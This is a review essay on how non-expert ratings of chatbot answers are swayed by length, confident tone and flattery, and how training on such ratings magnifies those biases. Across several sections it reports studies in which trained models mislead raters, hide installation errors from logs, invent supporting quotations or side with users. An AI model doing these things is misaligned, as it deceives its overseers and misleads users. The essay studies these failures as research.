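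Some of the major errors were absurd. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and a practice called "Floga", which combines playing the flute with yoga. Noticing this takes no training, so workers who missed it probably hadn't read the answer properly. The website made them wait 20 seconds before voting, but most people need closer to a minute to read two 100-word answers. Errors that current models make by accident are seldom so absurd, so hurried raters would probably miss even more of them.

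The graduates did better because they noticed errors, not because they ignored length. Averaged over the six kinds of answer, halving the length lowered ratings by about 150 points with the graduates and about 90 with the crowd. Some of that penalty is reasonable, since a 50-word answer usually contains less information. But the ratings don't support Wu and Aji's claim that the graduates were the least biased towards longer text, or the broader idea that better-educated raters are less influenced by length.

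Some kinds of answer appeared in as few as 28 of the graduates' comparisons, so differences of a few percentage points in the table could easily be noise. The gap between 83% and 59% for major errors is probably real.

Wu and Aji also asked about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, hoping that raters would pay more attention to facts. The crowd still gave similar accuracy ratings to short answers that were correct (963) and short answers with several major errors (955), while GPT-4 rated them 1158 and 746. Asking a more specific question seems to do little if raters aren't checking the facts.

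### Length and explanations

Shortening an answer also removes some of its content, which makes the effect of length hard to isolate. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) kept a model's answer the same and varied the explanation. GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 and GPT-4o answered either general trivia questions or exam questions from subjects such as physics. Lay participants saw an answer with a long explanation, a short one or none, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

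Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 words for short ones. Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long explanations.

The longer explanations didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the probability that a participant gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Participants averaged 0.57 with no explanation and 0.54 with a long one, a difference too small to mean much. The models' internal confidence, which participants never saw, had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78.

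Most participants couldn't have answered the exam questions alone. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Longer explanations might have made experts more accurate, since a physicist could use one to find the flaw in a physics answer, but Steyvers and colleagues didn't test any experts.

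Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found a similar effect on ratings of the answers themselves. They gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions each, choosing ones that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. Each question came with a response the researchers had prepared using ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. The response gave a right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the response justified its answer.

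| Mean rating of the justification, 1 to 7 | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| With an explanation | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| With sources | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| With both | 5.99 | 5.44 |

Rating an explained answer above a bare "yes" isn't a mistake in itself, because the explanation offers more justification. But explanations raised ratings almost as much when they supported false answers, which is worrying. The researchers got these explanations by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct, and raters apparently found them convincing.

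Sources helped a little, lowering participants' agreement with wrong answers from 78% when they saw the answer alone to 68% when they also had links but no explanation. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Those who opened one were right on 37% of the questions where the response was wrong, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to click, so this comparison isn't experimental, and those who clicked may have been more careful people.

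Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. Participants still agreed with 70% of the self-contradictory responses, compared with 83% of the other wrong responses with explanations. So lay people can notice a contradiction, as the ratings of answers from r/AskDocs also suggested.

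### Expressed doubt

How sure an answer sounds can matter more than how long it is. According to *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% of the time with "I'm completely sure it's". The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements for each phrase, but that is enough to detect a difference this large.

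Steyvers and colleagues also varied the stated confidence, and participants' estimates rose with each step from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure". In the versions with an explanation, the content changed along with the tone. When asked to sound unsure about a correct physics answer, GPT-3.5 made up a reason for doubt, that two carts stuck together might be moving in different directions. The versions without an explanation avoided this problem because they contained only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

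The effect also appears with medical questions. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. For some participants, half of the AI's answers expressed doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Others saw impersonal wording, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". First-person doubt reduced people's agreement with the system and their trust in its answers. Impersonal doubt had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

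The doubts appeared on both right and wrong answers, so they did not indicate which answers to believe. Participants who saw first-person doubts nevertheless got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. They could consult other sources, and the doubts may have prompted some of them to do so.

It can be reasonable to believe a confident answer more than a hesitant one, because a model's tone is useful evidence if the model sounds sure when it is likely to be right. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in those cases.

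None of these experiments on explanations and doubt included an expert group. The studies of unaltered answers give only conflicting hints about how experts respond to length. The physicians in Hannover preferred replies less than half as long as ChatGPT's, while Bologna and colleagues suspected that length had raised physicians' ratings of language models. Experts can check a claim without relying on its wording, but they may not do so when they are busy.

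### Agreement with the person asking

People may also rate an answer highly because it agrees with them. Excessive agreement or flattery from a model is usually called *sycophancy*. Sharma and colleagues, whose 2023 work Hosking and colleagues cite, found that optimising a model for human preferences can make it more sycophantic and less truthful. Early research on sycophancy mostly studied agreement with users' explicit claims, such as that Nice is the capital of France.

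Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often models approve of what users have done. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the poster to be at fault in every case. Eleven models, including GPT-5, sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

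The researchers then tested how people rate that kind of approval. In one experiment, 804 participants read one of four such posts and imagined that they had written it. They then read either GPT-4o's original reply, which told them they were not in the wrong, or a rewritten reply in a similar style, which agreed with the Reddit community that they were. Participants rated the approving reply about 9% higher for quality. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

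The approving reply also made participants see the author's behaviour as more justified and made them less willing to apologise or make amends. The researchers had written some of the replies in the tone of a close friend, but the tone didn't affect these judgements.

In a second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages. A hidden instruction told the model to treat the participant's behaviour either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Approval again raised quality ratings by about 9%, but the lack of a neutral version makes this result less informative. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and they were right to give a low mark to a chatbot that condemned them. The difference in ratings therefore combines a liking for flattery with a dislike of unfair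 criticism. The experiment with Reddit posts has less of this problem, since the community had already found the posters at fault.

However, a Reddit verdict isn't an expert judgement. A family therapist might disagree with it, or agree but still think a blunt reply would do more harm than good. Cheng and colleagues didn't ask any therapists to rate the replies, so the experiments can't show whether professional training protects against this bias. Participants didn't seem to notice the flattery, since they called the approving model objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one.

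Whether a reply approves of the reader depends on who is reading, which isn't true of its length or tone. If every rater sees the same reply and it takes one side in a quarrel, raters who sympathise with that side will tend to mark it up and those who sympathise with the other will tend to mark it down, so the two biases can partly cancel when researchers average the grades. Raters with no stake in the quarrel may be even less biased, though participants who only imagined writing the Reddit posts also preferred approval. Averaging doesn't help when a chatbot takes the side of whoever is using it, because each user then grades a reply that favours them.

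## What happens when models are trained on non-expert ratings

In the experiments above, people graded answers that already existed. If a confident tone earned an answer an extra half point, it changed only that answer's score. Training a model on those grades changes the answers it gives, so a bias that does little harm when a developer uses the ratings only to measure a model can do a lot of harm when the developer uses them to train it.

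### How training magnifies a bias

The rater model from earlier, R = aQ + bS + e, can illustrate this. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to one question, ten raters grade each answer, and the developer keeps the answer with the highest average grade. If quality (Q) and the surface cue (S) are independent and raters respond equally to both (a = b = 0.5), the average of ten grades correlates 0.65 with quality, as before, and 0.65 with the cue. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen answer is therefore about 0.65 × 1.77 = 1.14 standard deviations above average on both quality and the cue.

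The biased raters still picked a better answer than the model usually writes, but the same ten raters would have done better if they had ignored the cue, raising quality by 1.49. The grades also exaggerate the improvement. The winning answer's average grade is 1.37 points above the mean. Quality accounts for 0.57 of that, the cue for another 0.57 and random noise for the remaining 0.23. Using a new panel of raters would remove the noise's contribution, but the new raters would still reward the cue.

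Quality falls only if answers with more of the cue tend to be worse. If Q and S have a correlation of ρ across the model's answers, the change in quality is proportional to a + bρ, which is negative only when ρ is below −a/b. This can't happen if raters weight quality and the cue equally, and a trade-off then only slows the improvement. But if raters care twice as much about the cue as about quality (a = 0.25, b = 0.5) and the correlation is −0.7, the best-rated of 16 answers is 0.36 standard deviations below average in quality and 1.18 above average on the cue. Such a trade-off could arise in the lisinopril example, because deleting the warning about the kidneys makes the answer sound more confident but lowers its quality.

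Choosing among 16 ordinary answers also limits how much the cue can increase. With a small bias (a = 0.5, b = 0.1), choosing this way raises quality by 1.47 and the cue by only 0.29, so the bias hardly matters. Training, however, can take a model well outside its usual range. Suppose it can shift the model's tone by ten standard deviations but its medical soundness by only one, because learning to sound sure is much easier than learning pharmacology. The change in tone then adds 1.0 to the average grade and the gain in soundness adds 0.5, even though raters care five times as much about soundness. If sounding that sure means leaving out warnings, quality may fall even though the original answers showed no trade-off between tone and quality.

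Quality can rise early in training and fall later. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained a small language model to score well with an AI judge and tracked its quality with a separate "gold" rating. With one judge, the gold rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501 as training continued. On the usual Elo scale, the earlier version would win about 85% of comparisons with the later one. No human rated anything during this training, but a reward model built from human ratings is also an imperfect judge that a model can learn to exploit.

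### Summaries that pleased the labellers

An early attempt to train a language model on human preferences ran into this kind of problem. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Labellers hired through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, read each text and picked the best of four summaries. The researchers trained a reward model on 60,000 of these labels for each kind of text, then trained GPT-2 to write summaries that the reward model scored highly.

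They also limited how far GPT-2 could drift from its original way of writing. For a text x and a summary y, the model received

reward = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

where r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model writes the summary, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model would have written it. (This ρ is unrelated to the correlation above.) The penalty is large when the trained model favours text that the original would rarely have produced, and β sets how much that matters. In a test where an automatic measure of cheerfulness replaced the labellers, letting the model drift further earned it more reward but made its text less natural.

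The labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the original 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. The labellers liked the summaries from a program that just copied the first three sentences of every text even more, preferring them to the trained model's by 55% to 45% on Reddit posts and 60% to 40% on news.

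Ziegler and colleagues concluded that there was a "mismatch" between the quality they wanted the model to learn and the quality the labellers judged. They suspected that some labellers looked for copied sentences because copying is a quick sign that a summary is accurate.

Copying was a reasonable shortcut for producing accurate summaries. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the trained model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a version of GPT-2 trained to imitate the human summaries. Labellers were instructed to penalise inaccuracy, but their instructions didn't mention copying. The model had therefore learned something the researchers wanted, and much of what it missed was something they hadn't asked for. The result reflects a badly specified task as much as labellers' inability to judge.

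One result suggests that the labellers shared a habit the researchers didn't. On the Reddit summaries, two researchers picked the same best summary 61% of the time and two labellers 46% of the time, but a researcher and a labeller agreed only 38% of the time. Chance agreement would be 25%. This evidence is weak, because the margins of error nearly overlap and the paper's main text gives 46% as the agreement between researchers and labellers.

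Ziegler and colleagues found the copying by comparing the summaries with the original texts. More votes from the same labellers wouldn't have exposed it. The researchers called it "perilous" to test a model with the people whose choices had trained it, since a high score shows only that the model has learned to produce what they prefer.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Copied sentences are easy to spot once someone looks for them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training can also produce errors that people struggle to find. They used two tasks with known correct answers so they could measure human approval and correctness separately.

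In the first task, a model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The passages and questions came from QuALITY, a reading test in which three to five people, working without a time limit, had established the right answer. In the second task, a model wrote a Python program for a problem from APPS, a collection of coding challenges. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, an average of 34 tests.

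The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments on this kind of task. The other was more general and had learned from Chatbot Arena votes, which makes it the closest of the study's rewards to ordinary non-expert preferences.

For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they imitated one. People in a pilot study had typically checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts and 0.49 between true correctness and human verdicts. It's a reasonable imitation of hurried checking, but the programming model was never trained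 on anyone's ratings.

For each task, people then judged outputs for 250 questions from before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them. For question answering, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes per question with the passage on screen. For programming, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests of their own. The researchers paid more for correct verdicts and had already removed careless applicants.

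| Before → after training | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases, and with the Chatbot Arena reward it fell by 1.8 points. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the before and after rates are based on the same set of questions.

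With the task-specific reward, the false positive rate rose by 24 points but approval rose by only 6. If about half of the model's answers were right both before and after, raters must also have accepted roughly ten points fewer of the right answers. They had become worse at telling right from wrong, not just more generous. Their error rate of 58.5% was worse than tossing a coin, though the researchers counted "not sure" as rejecting the answer.

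The raters didn't put in less effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after, and spent slightly longer on programs (558 seconds, up from 540). Between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the task and reward, made more errors when rating the trained model.

Some of the raters' written reasons show what fooled them. When asked about open-access journals, the trained model defended a wrong answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the rater cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The original model also invented evidence, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and the model sometimes argued for one answer before choosing the other. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass every test the raters wrote. One of them passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The original model's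 program passed 58.3%, but it usually failed in a more obvious way.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, to see whether reinforcement learning would have this effect regardless of the reward. On 160 of the questions for each task, correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than before. Training on a flawed reward therefore seems to have made the wrong answers so convincing.

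The results don't show that the raters' lack of expertise caused the problem. The student programmers knew Python well, and Wen and colleagues call both groups expert. The reading task needed no specialist knowledge, but an average passage takes about 15 minutes to read, so three minutes was too short for anyone to check an answer properly. The study had no comparison group with more time or training. Someone who couldn't program at all might have done worse than the students, but that is a guess.

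### Whether a faulty setup caused the result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the study's code and found serious problems with the question-answering experiments. Both reward models scored an answer and its argument without being given the passage, so they could not check the argument against the story and could reward only how convincing it sounded. The human raters did have the passage, so the reward models were a poor imitation of them.

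The model in training had a related problem, because it saw only the first 482 tokens (roughly 360 words) of each story, when the average passage has about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified about 87% as insufficient. A model trained on such excerpts can learn to argue better, but it has little chance of learning to answer correctly.

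They first repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, and again the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. The trained models also picked "A" nearly every time in some runs and "B" nearly every time in others, so they were no longer choosing between the answers in any meaningful way. They then gave both models the full story, which required a newer model with room for longer texts. They also told this model to reason before answering, and told the reward model to distrust quotations that didn't appear in the story. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

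Another run kept the new model and prompts but left out the story text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story made a large difference. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text alone can't explain the original decline. The newer model or the new prompts must have mattered too.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's remaining wrong answers would have fooled people. They also didn't retrain the programming model, but they found that its setup cut off 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited its programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense code that raters found hard to read. The researchers suspect this explains only part of the programming result.

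Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said they deliberately hid the passage from the reward model because real people don't have time to check a long article for every answer. They also pointed out that other developers cut off long texts to save computing power, and that earlier research on AI debate had used judges who couldn't see the passage.

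The reply is only partly convincing. Many raters can't check what they read, and a reward model without the passage is one way to represent them. But the judgements behind the task-specific reward came from people whose instructions set no time limit, and according to Chandna and colleagues, the earlier debate research gave its judges other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. Cutting the story short for the model in training prevents it from doing the task and doesn't represent any weakness in raters.

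The remaining finding is narrower than the study's title suggests. When a reward can't detect correctness, training on it can produce wrong answers that people accept more often, even with the evidence in front of them. The study doesn't show how often this happens when a developer gives both models the information they need. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. A likely example is the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

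### Raters who see only part of what happened

Even if a developer gives the reward model everything the rater saw, there is still a problem if the rater didn't see enough. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what training does in that case, assuming raters who are not swayed by confidence or length.

In one example, an AI assistant installs graphics drivers on someone's computer, and the person rates it by reading a log. The assistant can hide error messages, so the log of a failed installation can look the same as the log of a successful one. If the rater believes a log without errors means an 80% chance of success, and success is worth 1 and failure 0, a hidden failure earns 0.8 and a visible failure earns 0, so training teaches the assistant to hide its errors.

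More generally, let J be the true average value of what a model does and J_obs the average value that raters believe it has. Raters overestimate some outcomes and underestimate others, so

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

where E⁺ is the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate. Training with unlimited comparisons finds the behaviour with the highest J_obs. Suppose this behaviour has a lower true value than the best one available. It must still look at least as good to the raters, so it has to make up the difference with a larger E⁺, a smaller E⁻ or both.

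Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation *deceptive inflation*. Hiding error messages is an example. They call it *overjustification* when a model gives up some true value to stop raters underestimating it. For example, an assistant might fill its output with tediously detailed logs to prove to a suspicious rater that the installation worked. A medical chatbot would be doing something similar if it padded a correct answer with needless explanation because bare answers get low marks.

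The theorem makes the fairly strict assumptions that what the rater sees depends in a fixed way on what happened, and that raters choose between outcomes according to their expected value, with some randomness. It doesn't prove that training always makes a model worse, because the behaviour that looks best may really be the best, and it doesn't give the size of the errors. If raters knew exactly how the model behaved and reasoned perfectly about it, J_obs would equal J and the problem would disappear. A rater who learns that an assistant hides its errors will stop trusting clean logs, but by then the developer may have trained on thousands of ratings.

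Developers can sometimes correct for information that raters lacked if they know what the raters saw and what the raters inferred from it. Lang and colleagues show that in some cases the ratings then contain enough information to recover the true values, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best. In other cases, two different sets of values would produce the same ratings, so collecting more ratings wouldn't show which set is correct.

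Expertise doesn't help raters when the evidence is hidden from them. An experienced engineer shown a clean log can't tell that the installation failed any better than a novice can. But Lang and colleagues point out that a rater who sees everything without fully understanding it may also miss a lie. Someone who has never heard of lisinopril is as unlikely to notice a missing warning about kidneys as a hidden error message. Hiring experts would help in the lisinopril case, but raters in the driver case need a better log.

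Wen and colleagues' raters had both problems to some extent. The passage was on the screen, but they could read only part of it in three minutes, and the programmers saw how a program behaved only on the few tests they had time to write. Lang and colleagues cite the study as evidence of behaviour consistent with deceptive inflation, though the doubts about its setup apply here too.

### Training on more accurate labels

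The direct way to measure how much training on non-expert ratings harms a model would be to have experts and non-experts rate the same answers, train one copy of the model on each set of ratings, and compare both copies against an independent standard. Neither Ziegler and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues did this. *EditScore* (2025) ran a comparison with the same structure for image editing, but used AI models as the raters.

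GPT-4.1 and the newer GPT-5 labelled the same examples, and a separate reward model was trained on each model's labels. GPT-5 labelled more accurately (0.755 against 0.705), but GPT-4.1's labels produced the better image editor.

Part of the explanation is that GPT-5's advantage didn't carry over to the reward models, which were almost equally accurate, at 0.638 for the one trained on GPT-5's labels and 0.637 for the one trained on GPT-4.1's. The researchers attribute the rest to how widely the scores were spread. Scores from GPT-4.1's reward model had a standard deviation of 2.87, compared with 2.53 for GPT-5's. A reward model that gives similar scores to good and bad outputs provides only a weak push towards the good ones.

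This is one comparison on one task, with GPT-4.1 standing in for a crowdworker and GPT-5 for a pharmacist, so we can't infer the size of the effect for human raters. However, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* similarly reports that the judge with the best accuracy on a fixed test wasn't necessarily the best one to train against.

If the same holds for people, a developer who replaced crowdworkers with specialists could be disappointed even if the specialists' grades were more accurate. Clinicians gave high marks to nearly all of the Nigerian pregnancy assistant's answers, and a reward model trained on scores like these would learn very little about which answers were better. Asking clinicians to choose the better of two answers would force them to distinguish between them, but when both are sound, many choices may depend on style.

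## Votes on public platforms and feedback from product users

Most of the raters described so far worked for researchers, who chose the answers and set the task. Far more ratings come from people who choose to compare models on a public website, or who use a chatbot with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Developers use these ratings to train models as well as to rank them. For instance, one of the reward models in Wen and colleagues' study was trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

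### What a record of votes can show

Chatbot Arena began collecting votes in April 2023. Chiang and colleagues report that about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each. The platform, now called Arena, claimed more than five million votes by February 2026.

Chatbot Arena's design rules out some common errors. Voters learn the models' names only after voting, so a famous name can't sway them, and Chiang and colleagues discard conversations that mention a model or its maker. The site also chooses which two models each voter compares, so a model can't do well by attracting generous voters.

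Voters write their own prompts, which is an advantage because they know best what they meant to ask. But people often ask about things they don't know. Someone who asks the question about ibuprofen and lisinopril, for example, probably can't tell which answer is right.

Chiang and colleagues expect most of their voters to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. Some will be experts on the subjects they ask about. Questions about multi-threading in C++, a common topic, probably come from programmers, so calling all the voters non-experts is an approximation.

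Researchers can use the record of votes to see whether votes are consistent, whether they go to longer answers and whether they change over time. The record doesn't show which answers were correct, so someone has to check the winning answer separately.

How much this matters depends on what the votes are meant to measure. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, call human preferences a direct measure of a chatbot's usefulness in open-ended conversation. On that view, an honest vote can hardly be wrong. But a developer who wants medically sound answers needs more than honest votes. The platform's founders seem to accept this, since their later paper cites agreement with experts as evidence that the votes are credible.

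### Experts voting on the same answers

Three teams that run public voting platforms have asked experts to judge a sample of comparisons that users had already voted on. Chiang and colleagues did this for Chatbot Arena. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) covers the same site's questions about images, and *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) covers a similar site where voters can run the programs that models write.

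| | Chatbot Arena | VisionArena | BigCodeArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counted as an expert | Graduate students at UC Berkeley | Four PhD students | Two people with over five years' programming experience |
| What they did | Checked facts, then chose | Gave their preference | Ran the code, then chose |
| Comparisons | 160 for each of two pairs of models | 516, with 100 labelled by three experts | 470 |
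| Voters agreed with experts | 73% to 83% | 72% without ties, 56% with ties | 80% and 86% |
| Experts agreed with one another | 79% and 90% | 77% without ties, 59% with ties | 83% |

For Chatbot Arena, the students compared answers from GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models, with answers from either Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. They didn't know which model wrote which answer, and they spent three to five minutes on each comparison, checking claims with a search engine. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between voters and experts to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. They think the experts disagreed with each other mostly over prompts that had no single right answer.

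Nearly all of the gap came from the pair in which the opponent was Llama. There, voters agreed with the two experts 73% and 78% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 90% of the time. When the opponent was GPT-3.5, the figures were 74% and 83% for voters and 79% for the experts. Perhaps Llama made more of the mistakes that a quick reader misses.

These percentages overstate the agreement, because voters and experts alike preferred GPT-4 Turbo most of the time. Against Llama, it won 81% of the time with voters and 87% to 89% with the experts. If each vote is treated as a choice between two options, chance alone would produce agreement of about 73% to 75% between voters and experts. The implied kappas are about −0.07 and 0.18 for voters with experts, compared with 0.51 between the experts. Against GPT-3.5, they are about 0.20 and 0.42 for voters with experts, and only 0.16 between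 the experts. These estimates are rough, since ties would lower the agreement expected by chance. Still, they suggest that voters were much better at identifying the stronger model overall than at recognising when the weaker model had given the better answer.

Voters and experts picked the same winner in both pairs, but this was an easy test because one model in each pair was much better. Models at the top of a leaderboard are usually much closer in quality. Voters also gave GPT-4 Turbo a smaller lead than either expert did, which would happen if voters missed some of its opponents' errors.

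The experts' training may have had little to do with the difference. The experts were graduate students, who are not specialists in most of the subjects people ask a chatbot about, but they were told to check facts and the voters were not. The comparison mainly shows the effect of a few minutes of fact-checking.

Chou and colleagues also compared rankings. Their four PhD students labelled five comparisons for each pair of models, and the researchers calculated Bradley-Terry scores from those labels. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.87 with the voters' ranking. The students agreed with the voters on only 56% of single votes when ties counted, but they agreed with one another only 59% of the time. Most of the voters' errors apparently cancelled out over many votes.

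The two rankings may match even more closely than measured, because 516 labels across 17 models leave only about 60 comparisons per model, and a ranking based on so few is noisy. But the models ranged from the best commercial systems to much weaker open ones, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get. The students gave their own preferences and were not told to check facts. If they liked long answers as much as the voters did, the rankings would agree because of a shared preference for length rather than a shared judgement of quality.

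BigCodeArena's voters did best. Their agreement with the two experts averaged 83.2%, the same as the experts' agreement with each other, and the kappas were 0.61 and 0.72. Zhuo and colleagues credit the chance to run the code. This is plausible, since anyone can see when a web page doesn't load. However, in 72% of recorded sessions, users interacted with the running program for 30 seconds or less.

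However, many of these votes may have come from experts. Zhuo and colleagues recruited 15 experienced programmers as volunteer voters, gave them detailed guidelines, and required them to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the models. The researchers then kept only conversations with at least two rounds in which the code had been run, a filter that favours the volunteers. The paper credits 15 of its co-authors with annotating data, presumably the same people. If the volunteers cast a large share of the votes, the check mostly compared experts with other experts.

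All three teams tested their own platforms and stood to benefit from a good result. But they have published many of the conversations and votes, so an independent group could have specialists relabel them. Ideally, the group would sort the questions by subject and send medical ones to clinicians and legal ones to lawyers, which none of these checks attempted.

### Adjusting rankings for style

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high on Chatbot Arena, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. *Does style matter?* (August 2024), by LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, attributed much of this to the length and formatting of the models' responses. When LMSYS adjusted for both, GPT-4o mini fell in the rankings and the best Claude models rose.

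The method, called *style control*, adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + γz)))

Here z is how much longer A's answer is than B's, on a normalised scale, and γ is how strongly votes depend on length. The full version has similar terms for headers, bold text and lists. Fitting it gives a style-adjusted score for each model and an estimate of how strongly votes depend on each style feature.

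The method can separate the effect of length from that of a model's other qualities because the difference in length between two models' answers varies from one comparison to the next. Suppose A beats B 65% of the time when its answers are much longer but only 55% of the time when the lengths are equal. The fit would attribute the extra ten percentage points to length and base A's lead on the 55%. If A's answers were always longer than everyone else's by the same amount, we couldn't tell from the votes how much of A's success was due to length.

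Chou and colleagues used the same method on votes about images and found that length mattered far more than formatting. The coefficient for length, γ, was 0.27 overall, 0.46 for requests to describe an image, and 0.19 for homework questions. If two models were equally good, a one-unit advantage in length would therefore raise a model's chance of winning from 50% to 57% overall, 61% for descriptions and 55% for homework. Voters may rely less on length when a question has a definite answer. Chou and colleagues attribute InternVL2's position as the highest-ranked open model largely to its style.

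Style control doesn't show that length caused the extra votes. Nobody assigned answers to be long or short, and a longer answer may also be more complete. In the rater model, R = aQ + bS + e, the grade R rises with the cue S at a rate of b + aρ, where ρ is the correlation between quality Q and the cue across a model's answers. If a = b = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the rate is 0.75, so the adjustment removes 50% more than it should and takes some deserved credit from the better answers. If ρ = −0.5, the rate is 0.25, and half of the bias remains.

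The adjustment also covers only the features that researchers measure. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added the number of emojis and how positive an answer sounds. Arena acknowledges that this analysis is still observational and that positive answers may also be better. None of these features measures how assertive an answer sounds, and an assertive tone seemed to make Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers less likely to notice factual errors.

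Whether a ranking should ignore style depends on its purpose. LMSYS says that people care about how an answer is written as well as its content, which is a good reason to keep style in a ranking of what people like. A developer who wants to know which model is most often correct has less reason to keep it. Even a style-adjusted ranking doesn't measure correctness, though, because voters can still overlook errors when two answers are the same length. A useful test would be whether experts who have checked the facts agree more closely with the adjusted ranking or the original one.

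Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also uses style control. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, the company has published its ranking code and some of its data, and has logged changes to its methods since July 2025. Outsiders can therefore check the calculations, but they can re-examine only the votes that Arena releases.

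Arena has also started to measure some qualities without asking voters. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a reliability score for AI agents based on how often their command-line instructions fail. A program can count these failures exactly, so the score doesn't depend on what voters know, but few of the qualities that experts assess are as easy to count.

### Careless votes

Nobody pays Arena's voters to be careful, and some probably vote without reading the responses. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, simulated this with 55,000 published votes on 64 models. They replaced some votes with random ones and recorded how the ranks of three models changed.

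When 10% of the votes were replaced, Llama 2 13B rose from 39th to 34th place, Mistral 7B fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama 2 7B stayed 21st. Replacing 1% of the votes moved Mistral 7B down two places. Zhao and colleagues say they can't estimate how many real votes are careless, so 10% is an assumption.
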